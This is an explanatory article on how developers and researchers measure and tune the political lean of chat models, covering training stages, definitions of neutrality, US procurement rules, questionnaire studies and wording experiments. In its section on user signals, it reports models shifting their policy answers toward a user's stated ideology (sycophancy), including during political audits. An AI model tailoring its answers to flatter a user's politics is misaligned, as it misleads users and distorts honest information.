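# Attempts to tune the political leaning of language models and their measured results

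## What it means to tune a language model's political leaning

A large language model is a computer program that writes text. A chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer users as an assistant. People ask chat models about abortion, taxes and immigration, or have them draft speeches on such subjects, and the answers can favour one side. A model's *political lean* is the side its answers favour and how strongly they favour it. Lean is always relative to a stated measure, so the same model may score well left of centre on a questionnaire and near the middle on an essay task, and both results can be right.

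Tuning a language model's political leaning means changing it on purpose. Most published tests find that models lean left, including a Washington Post test summarised in Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. A developer who wants a neutral model therefore usually has to move it to the right or stop it from taking sides. Researchers have also pushed models towards a chosen side, mostly to learn how far such changes reach.

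### How developers make a chat model, and where its lean can change

A developer starts with a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and trains it on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training corrects the weights slightly after each wrong guess. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to the department's contracting officers, includes next-token prediction in its definition of a language model.

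This training produces a *base model*, which continues text and does little else. Given the opening of a socialist pamphlet, it will produce more of the same, and it will do likewise for a libertarian one. Its political leaning is therefore a matter of which continuations it makes more likely when the opening doesn't indicate a position. A developer can shift that leaning by choosing or reweighting the training text, but this method is imprecise and expensive. Nobody can predict how much a given share of newspaper editorials will change the model's answers on rent control, and finding out takes another long training run.

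The next step is *fine-tuning*, which trains the existing model further on chosen examples. These are typically questions paired with good answers, and training adjusts the model's weights until it produces similar answers. If the examples on abortion all present both positions, the model will tend to do the same, perhaps even on questions the examples don't cover. Fine-tuning can also shift the model's political leaning unintentionally, because whoever writes the examples must choose a tone and which facts to include.

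In *preference training*, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, people or another model rate them, and the training makes the better-rated kind more likely. Raters' own politics can get in here, as can the written instructions they follow. A developer can also use this stage deliberately. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes "character training", in which the company rewards answers that come closer to a list of written traits. One of them, in the first person, is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Anthropic has trained on traits of this kind since early 2024 and still calls the process experimental. (Developers often call fine-tuning and preference training together "post-training".)

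The last place is the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Changing it doesn't alter the model's weights, so a developer can rewrite or withdraw it in an afternoon. Anthropic has put its rules on political even-handedness into Claude's system prompt and reports that such prompts can make "a substantial difference" but are not foolproof. Anthropic also lets companies that use Claude through its programming interface set other values, within its usage policy, so Claude may lean differently in another company's product than on Anthropic's own site.

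Resellers can also add their own prompts, fine-tuning, and filters that block certain outputs. A June 2026 draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, named training-data selection and fine-tuning among the ways ideological content can enter a model, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

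Researchers can also use *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs. As the network processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, *h*. Researchers record these lists for left-leaning and right-leaning passages, take the average difference between the two groups, *v*, and add a multiple of it as the model writes, so that *h* becomes *h* + *αv*. The method matters to the question of precision because *α* is a single number that researchers can adjust. But *α* sets the size of the change to the internal signals, so researchers still have to measure how much a given value shifts the model's political lean and what else it changes.

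### Two aims, and several meanings of "neutral"

A developer may tune a model toward a *neutrality target*, meaning the developer's own statement of what an unbiased answer looks like, or toward a chosen lean. Both use the same tools. A chosen lean is easier to specify, because a developer who wants a conservative model can collect conservative writing and ask conservatives to check the result. Overshooting a chosen lean may also do the developer's purpose no harm, whereas overshooting neutrality gives the model the opposite lean. There is a market for models with a political lean. Mediaite quotes the Post on models marketed as conservative, including Elon Musk's Grok, whose developer publicly reworked its political answers in 2025.

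There is no equivalent group to ask about neutrality, and definitions of it conflict. In the United States, for example, surveys have long found large majorities in favour of requiring voters to show photo identification at the polls. A model placed at the midpoint of public opinion would therefore support the requirement, and many Democratic politicians would call that answer Republican. A model that gives equal coverage would discuss election security and citizens who lack identification at the same length, as if the public were evenly divided. A model that refuses to discuss the merits would take no side, but it would not help a student writing an essay on the issue.

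Tuning a model for factual accuracy gives yet another result. On voter identification laws, an accurate answer may annoy both camps about equally. Investigators have documented very few cases of voters impersonating others at the polls, which weakens a common argument for the laws, but several large studies have found that the laws have little effect on overall turnout, which weakens a common argument against them. On other questions the evidence mostly supports one side, so an accurate answer will register as a lean on any measure that counts arguments for each party.

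Developers' targets mix these definitions. According to Mediaite, a Google spokeswoman told the Post that Gemini should give balanced answers that favour no ideology. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on every topic, to offer several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and to make the best case for most viewpoints on request. Under Anthropic's approach, equal coverage applies only where consensus is lacking, and somebody has to make that judgement, which is often political itself.

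To measure the result, Anthropic sends a model the same request from opposing political sides and gives it three separate scores. *Even-handedness* measures whether both sides get equal help, depth and quality. The other two measure how often the model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses. Separate scores make sense because a model can help both sides equally without mentioning any counterarguments. The company concedes that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

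### Why developers act

User complaints are one reason to tune a model's political leaning. Some became notorious, such as those about an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, and another that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other groups. Both examples appear in the opening section of Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Donald Trump signed on 23 July 2025.

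The order added a commercial reason, since federal agencies may now buy only language models built in line with two principles. "Truth-seeking" covers accuracy, objectivity and open acknowledgement of uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and that developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgements in the outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet that last condition by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. Neutrality here therefore depends partly on intention and openness, and the order sets no score that a model must reach. Officials writing the guidance must "account for technical limitations".

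Vought (2025) issued that guidance on 11 December 2025, as director of the Office of Management and Budget, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. His memo requires agencies to write the principles into every new contract for a language model and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. It restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for basic documentation and a channel for user feedback. For riskier uses, they may also ask about training, system prompts, filters and the vendor's bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of politically opposed prompts. The memo lapses after two years unless the office extends it.

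The order and Vought's guidance still governed purchases in late 2026, though agencies had begun to apply them differently. In May, the Department of Energy made a contract clause on the two principles mandatory. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that a Pentagon procurement memo of 20 October called compliance with both documents mandatory. The memo also supplied model contract language. Pentagon contractors get 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

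The GSA, by contrast, loosened its requirements. Its clause took effect on 19 October, one day before the date on the Pentagon memo, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reported that the final text dropped the ban on embedding ideological judgements and most references to "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to ensure the model answers factually. The government keeps the right to run automated assessments for bias and "unsolicited ideological content".

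### Five tests of a precise adjustment

Suppose a measure scores a model's answers from −1 (every answer wholly left) to +1 (every answer wholly right), with 0 as the target for neutrality. An adjustment is precise to the extent that it passes five tests.

Size is the distance between the lean after the adjustment and the target. A change that goes past its target is an *overshoot*, a term that also covers behaviour nobody wanted. Scope is where the change appears. It should appear only on the topics the developer meant to adjust, and a change on other topics or tasks is *spillover*. Consistency across wordings means that the new lean holds when a user rephrases the question or asks for an essay instead of a yes or no. Persistence means that the new lean survives the next revision of the model or its instructions. A partial or full return of the old lean is a *regression after an update*.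 Degradation is whatever the model loses elsewhere, such as factual accuracy or willingness to help.

The procurement documents cover parts of this list. On persistence, the Department of Energy names "drift monitoring" as a form of independent testing, and the GSA clause, by FedScoop's account, gives contractors seven days to report a change that materially increases bias in the outputs. Vought suggests asking vendors for scores on helpfulness, honesty and accuracy, which could show whether tuning has made a model worse in those respects, but he sets no acceptable limits for any of them.

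An example with invented numbers shows how the tests can give different results. A developer finds that a model has a lean of −0.40 on every topic, wants a lean of 0, and fine-tunes the model on balanced answers about some of the topics. The developer then measures the lean again.

| Topics (all figures invented) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the fine-tuning examples | −0.40 | +0.10 | +0.50 |
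| Not in the examples | −0.40 | −0.30 | +0.10 |

The developer wanted a change of 0.40 on the trained topics and got 0.50, a quarter too much, so the model now leans slightly right. With a tolerance of 0.05, the tuning fails on size, though the model is far closer to neutral than before and many developers would be pleased with it. The tuning also fails on scope, for a reason that depends on the aim. If the developer meant to change only the trained topics, the 0.10 change on the other topics is spillover. If the developer wanted a neutral model throughout, three quarters of the old lean remains on the topics the examples left out. These numbers are not enough to judge the remaining tests, because they come from one set of wordings and one version of the model, and no other abilities were checked.

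An average can hide these differences between topics. On a twenty-item questionnaire with fifteen items on trained topics and five on others, the adjusted model's mean is (15 × 0.10 − 5 × 0.30) / 20 = 0.

### The dispute over fine control

It may be unrealistic to expect a model to pass all five tests. Some hold that designers overestimate how precisely they can set one property of a complex learned system. Political lean depends on many weights that also affect tone, factual recall and refusals, so training that changes one of these may change the others. In the text from which the model learned, a writer's view of gun control is a fair guide to the same writer's view of climate policy, so training on one topic could also shift the model's answers on others. Developers also can't train directly on a target such as "0.40 less left" and must rely on examples that somebody judged to be balanced.

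Some critics of the federal rules raise similar objections. In *‘Hallelujah’*, Will (2026) reported a procurement scholar's view that the neutrality requirement is unworkable both technically and contractually. In the same article, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complained instead that "ideological content" means different things to different people, an objection that would apply even if developers had perfect control.

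Others answer that post-training routinely sets model behaviour. A base model may respond to a question with five more questions. After post-training, it answers politely in the user's language and declines to help build a bomb. Developers did not have to find a weight that controls politeness before they could train for it. They argue that if developers can instil all these behaviours, it would be odd if they could not also instil political balance.

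I think the sides are partly talking about different achievements. The routine successes mostly show that developers can move a model's behaviour a long way in an intended direction, while the sceptics doubt that developers can stop at a chosen value without changing anything else.

Politeness also differs from political balance because raters mostly agree on whether a response is polite. When raters disagree about the right answer to a political question, such as one about voter identification, the training signal is unclear.

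Developers can reply that they measure the model's leaning, adjust it and measure again until the score reaches the target. Repeated measurement can make even a crude adjustment work, just as a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees with a heater that can only switch on and off. But the result depends on what the test measures. A developer who relied on the twenty-item questionnaire above would stop at an overall score of 0 while both groups of topics were still off target.

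## Questionnaire studies of where models stand

Researchers began giving political questionnaires to chat models within months of ChatGPT's release. They take statements written for human respondents, make the model choose from a fixed list of answers, and convert the choices into a political position. These tests are easy to run and apply the same procedure to every model, and many of the published findings that models lean left come from them.

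### From answers to a position

Unless told to choose an answer, a chat model often responds to a political statement by summarizing the arguments. Researchers therefore instruct it to pick one option from a list, then match its reply to one of those options. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) used a second language model to match the replies and flag refusals and incoherent answers. He presented each item separately so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. Chat models also choose words partly at random, so the same model may agree with a statement on one run and disagree on the next. To account for this, he ran every test ten times per model and averaged the results.

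The scoring is mostly addition. Each answer moves the position left or right by some points, and the wording of the statement determines whether agreeing moves it left or right. Suppose a strong answer is worth 0.6 points and a mild one 0.2, with moves to the left counted as negative.

| Statement (all invented) | Agreement counts as | Model's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower taxes on business benefit everyone | right | disagree | −0.2 |
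| The state should own the railways | left | strongly agree | −0.6 |
| Rent control does more harm than good | right | agree | +0.2 |
| The rich should pay much higher taxes | left | agree | −0.2 |

The total is −0.8. If the questionnaire had 18 economic items and the other 14 produced the same mix of scores, the economic score would be −0.8 × 18/4 = −3.6, on a scale from −10.8 to +10.8. Two of the four statements are worded in each direction so that a model that simply agreed with all of them would score 0, and its habit of agreeing wouldn't register as a political lean.

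This arithmetic requires the model to choose from a list of answers, which is also the method's main weakness. As Rozado points out, users rarely make a chatbot do this, so the score is poor evidence of what an ordinary user would read. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the method despite this limitation because the study collected millions of responses, and generating that many long answers would have taken too much computing.

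### The Political Compass Test

The questionnaire researchers use most often is probably the Political Compass Test, which has been online since 2001. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) describes its 62 propositions, which range from the economy to religion and sex. Respondents can agree or disagree with each one, strongly or not, but there is no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives two coordinates, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

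The website does not publish its weights. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked them out by submitting 372 random answer sheets and fitting a linear formula to the coordinates it returned. On 50 held-out sheets, the formula's typical error was about 0.003 points on a scale from −10 to +10. In the formula, 18 propositions affect the economic coordinate, 43 affect the social one, and one affects neither. Changing the answer to a single proposition from one extreme to the other moves the coordinate it affects by an average of 1.11 points for economic propositions and 0.47 for social ones.

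The economic score is noisier than the social score because it is based on fewer, more heavily weighted items. Random answers average out at the centre over many runs, but a single random run typically lands about 2 points away from it on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. A single run that puts a model at −1.5 on the economic axis is therefore weak evidence of any lean. Unlike the invented example, the test is also unbalanced, because agreement moves the score in one direction on 31 of the 43 social items and in the other direction on only 12. A model that always picked "strongly disagree" would score 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which would look like a marked authoritarian lean but would result only from its habit of disagreeing.

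The best-known results, from Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), cover 24 chat models of the now-outdated GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation. On the Political Compass, the models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis, which is left and libertarian. They also came out left of centre on other questionnaires, but by different amounts. Their average economic score on the Political Compass was about 2.1 standard deviations from the centre, compared with 1.1 on the left–right axis of the Political Coordinates Test (the standard deviation here measures how much the models differed from one another). The consistent direction is good evidence that the lean was real, but its size varied between tests, which makes it hard for a developer to correct the lean by the right amount.

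Debevc and colleagues provide more recent figures, though still from 2025, for eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. They measured the probability that a model gave to each option instead of sampling answers, and they averaged over 300 versions of the test because wording and language also affect the score. The larger models again scored as left-libertarian. The smallest, a Gemma model with one billion weights, scored near the centre.

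A score near 0, like the small model's, does not prove that a model is neutral, because a model that hardly responds to the content of the statements can also get one. For each item, Debevc and colleagues checked whether the model's most likely answer pointed in the left-libertarian direction. The small model's answers did so 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, compared with about 70% on both axes for the largest Gemma model.

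In the same study, Debevc and colleagues made a crude attempt at tuning by telling the models, in the prompt, to answer as centrists. The largest Gemma model then gave far fewer strong answers, down from 61% to 21% on economic items and from 57% to 26% on social ones. But the share of its economic answers that leaned left fell only from 71% to 64%, and the share of its social answers did not fall at all. When told instead to be authoritarian and left-wing, the models (excluding the smallest) gave left-wing answers on 74% of economic items but authoritarian answers on only 48% of social ones, slightly below chance.

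### Comparing models with parties

The designers of the Political Compass chose its centre about 25 years ago, and it may not match the middle of any electorate. Some researchers instead compare models with political parties. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes the Wahl-O-Mat before major elections, and more than nine million people used the latest edition on its first day. Users answer yes, neutral or no to 38 statements and see how closely they match each party. Identical answers score 1, answers one step apart score ½, and opposite answers score 0. If a party says yes to three statements and a model answers yes, neutral and no, the match is (1 + ½ + 0)/3, or 50%.

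Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, put the 38 statements to a handful of open models, mostly from the Llama and Mistral families. They calculated each model's left–right position by assigning imaginary Bundestag seats in proportion to its agreement with the five parties in the Bundestag, then averaging the seats' positions. Every model came out left of centre, and the larger ones were further left. Models with seven or eight billion weights were on average 9% of the way from the centre to the left end, while those with 32 billion were at 14% and the largest at 22%. DeepSeek R1, the only Chinese model, scored in the middle of the group.

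Those percentages depend on the scale used by Exler and colleagues, who spaced the parties evenly in seating order. This puts the Greens at exactly 0, between the Social Democrats and the Christian Democrats. Few German voters would call the Greens the political centre, so the distances mean little outside this study, though the comparison between models still holds. A model that answers at random matches all the parties about equally and scores near 0, and Debevc and colleagues found that larger models answer more consistently. Some of the apparent leftward drift with size could therefore be a lean that smaller models also have but that their inconsistent answers hide.

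A few dozen statements cover only a small part of politics, and someone has to select them. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, used motions on which parliaments had voted: 2,701 from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They removed each motion's preamble, which often contains persuasive language, and told the model to vote for or against (in Spain it could also abstain). In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with conservative and far-right ones. The pattern held when the researchers reworded the instruction. The models tested all date from 2024 or earlier and include GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, two generations of Llama and other small systems.

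Chen and colleagues also placed the models on a map built from an expert survey, in which political scientists rate parties on economics and on cultural values. They fitted a formula that predicts a party's rating from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes. In the Dutch case, the two methods partly disagree. The models resembled progressive parties by direct agreement, but on the map's cultural axis they scored about 5 to 6, near the Christian Democrats, while most of the progressive parties scored 1 to 2. A formula of this kind tends to place a model near the middle if its votes follow no party closely, which may explain some of the gap. Direct agreement can also mislead, because a model that approves nearly everything will match whichever parties approve most. How far left these models appear therefore depends a good deal on the calculation, even when the votes are the same.

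Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't require locating the political centre. They showed a model the same motion twice, once with no sponsor named and once attributed to a particular party, and counted how often its vote changed. Attribution to a right-wing party generally lowered support, and GPT-4o mini showed this effect strongly in all three countries. Only the named sponsor differed, so the motion's merits can't account for the change.

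*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used votes differently, asking models to predict how members of the European Parliament had voted. The predictions were more accurate for left-leaning and centrist groups. This is weaker evidence of a lean, because a model's training data may have included more about some groups than others.

### Rozado's combined ranking

In 2025 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published a study by Rozado that combined a questionnaire score with three other measures. He tested 20 chat models, six base models, and two models fine-tuned on partisan text, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, which he labels ideologically aligned.

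For the questionnaire measure, Rozado averaged the results of three tests, including the Political Compass. He also had the models write policy recommendations and comments on 290 public figures. He compared the models' vocabulary with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress (for example, "gun violence" versus "illegal immigrants"), and used a model to label the slant of the recommendations and the warmth of the comments. He checked the vocabulary measure on a million news articles, where it correlated at 0.80 with an outside organisation's ratings of the outlets' bias. All four measures placed the chat models left of centre on average. They also placed LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT on the expected sides, which suggests that the measures can detect a political lean.

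Rozado combined the four measures by subtracting each one's average across models, dividing by its standard deviation, and taking the mean of the results. This makes the different scales comparable, but a combined score of 0 then describes a typical model in the sample rather than a neutral one. The scores therefore only rank the models relative to one another. Google's Gemma 1.1 2b and xAI's Grok Beta ranked as the least biased chat models, and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the most biased. Rozado notes that a different mix of methods might have produced a different order.

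The publisher's politics are a reason to check the work, and Rozado posted his prompts, the models' responses and the grader's labels so that others can. The leftward direction also matches what the university teams in Germany, the Netherlands and Slovenia found. I would be more cautious about the top of the ranking. Gemma 1.1 2b is a very small model, and given the results of Debevc and colleagues, some of its apparent moderation may have been noise. Rozado raises the same doubt about the base models. They scored slightly left on his other measures, and may have scored near the centre on the questionnaires because they often answered incoherently.

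### Averages and spread

A moderate average can come from noise or from strong answers that cancel out. In the hand-scored example above, the total of −0.8 could have come from four mild left-wing answers, or from two strong left-wing answers, a mild left-wing answer and a strong right-wing one. Users would find a model that gave the second set of answers far more opinionated, although its average would be the same.

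Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* found this pattern in Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Promptfoo makes software for testing language models, and the article is also a tutorial for that software. The company gave Grok 4 and three competitors 2,500 political statements, many of them machine-generated. Each model had to agree or disagree in one sentence without hedging, and a language model rated each answer on a seven-point scale from left to right.

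The table converts the results to the earlier scale of −1 (left) to +1 (right). Spread is the standard deviation of a model's answers. The typical distance from the centre is the square root of (average² + spread²), so strong answers on either side increase it.

| Model | Average lean | Spread | Typical distance from centre | "Extreme" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.49 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 30.8% |
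| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.44 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 57.8% |
| Grok 4 | −0.31 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.29 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 38.7% |

Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 have almost the same average score, left of centre. But Grok gave extreme answers to 67.9% of the statements and centrist answers to 2.1%, while Claude gave centrist answers to 16.1%. Grok's individual answers were typically the furthest from the centre of the four models, even though its average was the second closest. In examples listed by Promptfoo, Grok strongly agreed that free-market capitalism is the best way out of poverty and that corporate taxes should fall, and the grader scored both answers as far right. Grok also strongly agreed with a $15 minimum wage and with sharing corporate profits among workers, which the grader scored as far left, so the four answers average 0.

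The percentages are less reliable than they look. "Extreme" covers the two outermost grades on each side, four of the seven, so a model that used every grade equally often would give extreme answers 57% of the time. The ban on hedging also pushes answers outward. Promptfoo's left, centre and right shares add up to more than 100%, and the article names the grader inconsistently. When each of the four models graded all the answers, the average lean they assigned ranged from −0.32 to −0.44, a wider gap than the one between Grok and Claude, so the order of those two is not meaningful. The difference in spread is much larger. All four models answered the same statements under the same instructions, and questionnaires are well suited to this kind of comparison.

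*PoliticsBench* (2026) found a similar contrast with role-play scenarios instead of a questionnaire. On its scale, from −100 for the most conservative to +100 for the most liberal, seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39. Grok was the exception. Its mean was −7.81, too close to 0 to count as a lean with only 20 scenarios, and its standard deviation of 30.83 was nearly four times GPT's 8.13. (The paper also gives Grok a score of −22.7, but only the smaller figure fits its significance test.)

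Promptfoo went further and suggested that xAI had deliberately overcorrected. Grok's average on statements about Elon Musk and his companies was closer to the centre than its overall average, which Promptfoo took as a sign that xAI had made the model harsher on its owner. But a lower score on Promptfoo's scale means a more right-wing answer, not necessarily a more critical one. Even a well-chosen scale could not show intent, because a developer can get the same answers by training for them or by accident. Evidence of intent has to come from instructions, training records or the developer's own account.

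The average and spread of a model's answers are separate targets for a developer adjusting it. The centrist instruction reduced the strength of Gemma's answers but left most of their lean. A developer could also make the opposite mistake by adding strong right-wing answers to a left-leaning model until its average reached 0. The model would then pass a test of its average lean while taking a side in nearly every reply.

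## Experiments that change the wording, format or access route

A questionnaire score comes from one set of questions asked in one way. Other experiments keep the model fixed and vary the wording, the language, the answer format, what users disclose about themselves, or whether the request goes through a consumer app or a developer's interface. Anyone who tunes a model needs to know how much these factors change its score, because such a change can be mistaken for an effect of the tuning.

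### Forced answers and paraphrases

Much of the criticism of political questionnaires goes back to *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. Röttger and his colleagues found 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models, and ten of them pressed the model to pick one of the four options. When the team left out that instruction, three of the four GPT models gave no usable answer to any of the 62 propositions, and even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, failed to choose about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, 95 included a statement that the model can't express an opinion, 63 argued both sides, and only 6 were refusals. A developer who defines neutrality as covering both sides would count many of those replies as correct, but the standard instruction excludes them by requiring the model to pick an option.

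The team also tried ten paraphrases of the opening question on two models, with random sampling switched off. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" the propositions, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to state its opinion. On 23 of the 62 propositions, it agreed under one paraphrase and disagreed under another. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten paraphrases, so the wording changed the size of the lean much more than its direction.

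Finally, the researchers replaced the options with writing tasks, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance on the proposition. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. On economic questions, about two thirds of GPT-3.5's changes were from a left-leaning to a right-leaning answer. But no proposition changed from disagreement to agreement, which suggests that the format changed how readily the models agreed, as well as, or instead of, their political leaning.

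Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, built a measure that separates the two. They object that the Political Compass Test is poorly documented and contains loaded statements and an item on astrology, so they added statements from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. For each of 89 statements, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase and a version with the opposite politics. For example, a statement favouring a strong leader who needn't bother with parliament became one favouring a democratic leader who works with it. They combined each of the three wordings with ten lead-ins, making 30 versions of each item. Three runs on each of 11 models produced 88,110 answers, nearly all in free text.

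*B*(left) is the share of answers that agree with left-wing statements minus the share that disagree, and *B*(right) is the same difference for right-wing statements. The lean is (*B*(right) − *B*(left)) / 2, on the same scale from −1 to +1 as before. For example, a model that agrees with 80% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20% has a *B*(left) of 0.6. If it also agrees with 70% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 30%, its *B*(right) is 0.4 and its lean is (0.4 − 0.6) / 2 = −0.1. The same model would look firmly left-wing on a test made up only of left-wing statements.

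With this correction, chat models still leaned left, generally more so than base models. The Political Compass items exaggerated the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5, and the size of the lean often varied with the prompt. The models date from 2023 and early 2024. Faulborn and colleagues discarded about a third of the answers because their classifier could not label them with confidence. If many of those answers were hedged, the remaining ones would make the models look more decided than they were.

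### Signals of the user's politics

Real users' wording often carries political information, unlike a swap of "opinion" for "view". Someone who writes "illegal immigrants" probably votes differently from someone who writes "undocumented migrants". In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested whether models move towards the politics implied by such wording. They covered ten contentious topics across the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, using 23 of the 30 possible combinations of topic and country. Seven of the ten models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. The three closed models were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, all small commercial models of the current generation or close to it.

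One set of prompts changed only the terminology. Models had to say whether the UK should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" after Russia's "unprovoked invasion", or to "the Kiev regime" in response to its "special military operation". Another set built a premise into the question, such as that immigrants pay taxes or that immigration depresses wages. The last set put a short biography of the user in front of an ordinary survey question. The researchers invented 2,700 users by combining political ideology, race, gender, age and education.

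The table gives the difference between answers to opposing signals, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each range runs from the least to the most affected model.

| Signal and answer format | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology, multiple choice | 0.51 to 1.55 | 0.16 to 1.01 |
| Terminology, free text | 0.27 to 0.92 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Premise, multiple choice | 0.37 to 1.26 | 0.34 to 0.92 |
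| Premise, free text | 1.02 to 2.21 | 0.70 to 1.79 |
| User's stated ideology, multiple choice | 0.83 to 1.48 | 0.61 to 0.68 |

Every difference was in the political direction of the signal. Across all ten models and both formats, terminology made an average difference of 0.74 points on a scale four points wide. That equals 0.37 on a scale from −1 to +1, almost the size of the −0.40 lean in the invented tuning example given earlier. Changing the terms also reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku and Gemini did so in fewer than 1%.

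The premise figures need more caution because, in multiple choice, the two sides' statements were separate claims rather than rewordings of one question. A model that mildly agrees both that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive and that immigration depresses wages scores 4 on the first claim and 2 on the second, where agreement is scored in the opposite direction. This counts as a two-point effect, although many economists could accept both claims in some form without contradiction. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues therefore describe the premise result as a difference in agreement, not a change in policy stance.

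Before collecting data, the team predicted that free text would generally show larger effects than multiple choice, but the prediction failed. Premises had more influence in free text for eight of the ten models, while terminology had more influence in multiple choice for nine. The prompts may explain the difference. A free-text premise question might ask *how* immigration depresses wages, and a model that answers in 50 words or fewer will tend to use them to explain the premise. With a terminology question, free text leaves room for qualifications that a five-point scale doesn't allow. A developer can't assume that switching from questionnaires to essays will make a test more or less sensitive.

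Free-text answers also require a model grader, and the study's evidence from them is weaker for closed commercial models. The researchers used three graders and took the middle score. Any two graders placed an answer on the same side, or both in the middle, only 40% to 58% of the time for closed models, compared with 70% to 78% for open-weight models. The human check covered only answers from open-weight models. The direction of the effects seems secure, since all 60 stayed positive when the researchers used each grader alone.

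The user's stated ideology affected answers far more than race, gender, age or education, whose effects were small and inconsistent. Models gave more liberal answers to self-described liberals and more conservative answers to self-described conservatives, a kind of accommodation researchers call *sycophancy*. Gemini was excluded from the comparison because it gave usable ratings for only 59% of the biography prompts. Its answers were missing more often for conservative users than for liberal ones. Most scoring leaves out missing answers, which would have hidden that difference.

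Sycophancy can also affect questionnaire scores. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading models three standard instruments, including the Political Compass Test, and changed only who the asker claimed to be. Across 30,990 responses, the scores shifted with the claimed identity. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that standard audits partly measure how a model adjusts its answers to the kind of person it infers is asking. If so, some of the measured left lean could come from prompts that resemble a social scientist's.

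Users often disclose far more than these experiments did. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) followed a West Virginia voter who spent hours going over his ballot with ChatGPT. He said he usually votes Republican except when the candidate belongs to the MAGA movement, and that he is on the left on immigration. Rafael Batista, a researcher interviewed by NPR, worries that in such a conversation the model may select information that reinforces the user's existing lean. This voter wanted some adaptation, because he had asked for help applying his own values, and a model that ignored them would have been of little use. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues instead asked models about policy, and a user's ideology is no reason to answer those questions differently.

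### English and Chinese prompts

The language of the prompt can also change the result. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) inserted 60 issues from American and Chinese news reports into 100 writing requests, such as a letter to a boss or the plot of a novel. With three framings of each issue and two languages, this gave 36,000 prompts per model. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the answers on a scale from wholly supportive to wholly critical of the issue.

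The next table shows the percentage of supportive answers minus the percentage of critical ones, calculated from the distributions that Lim and Röttger published. GPT-4o-mini and Llama come from American developers, and DeepSeek and Qwen come from Chinese developers.

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
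| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen 3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

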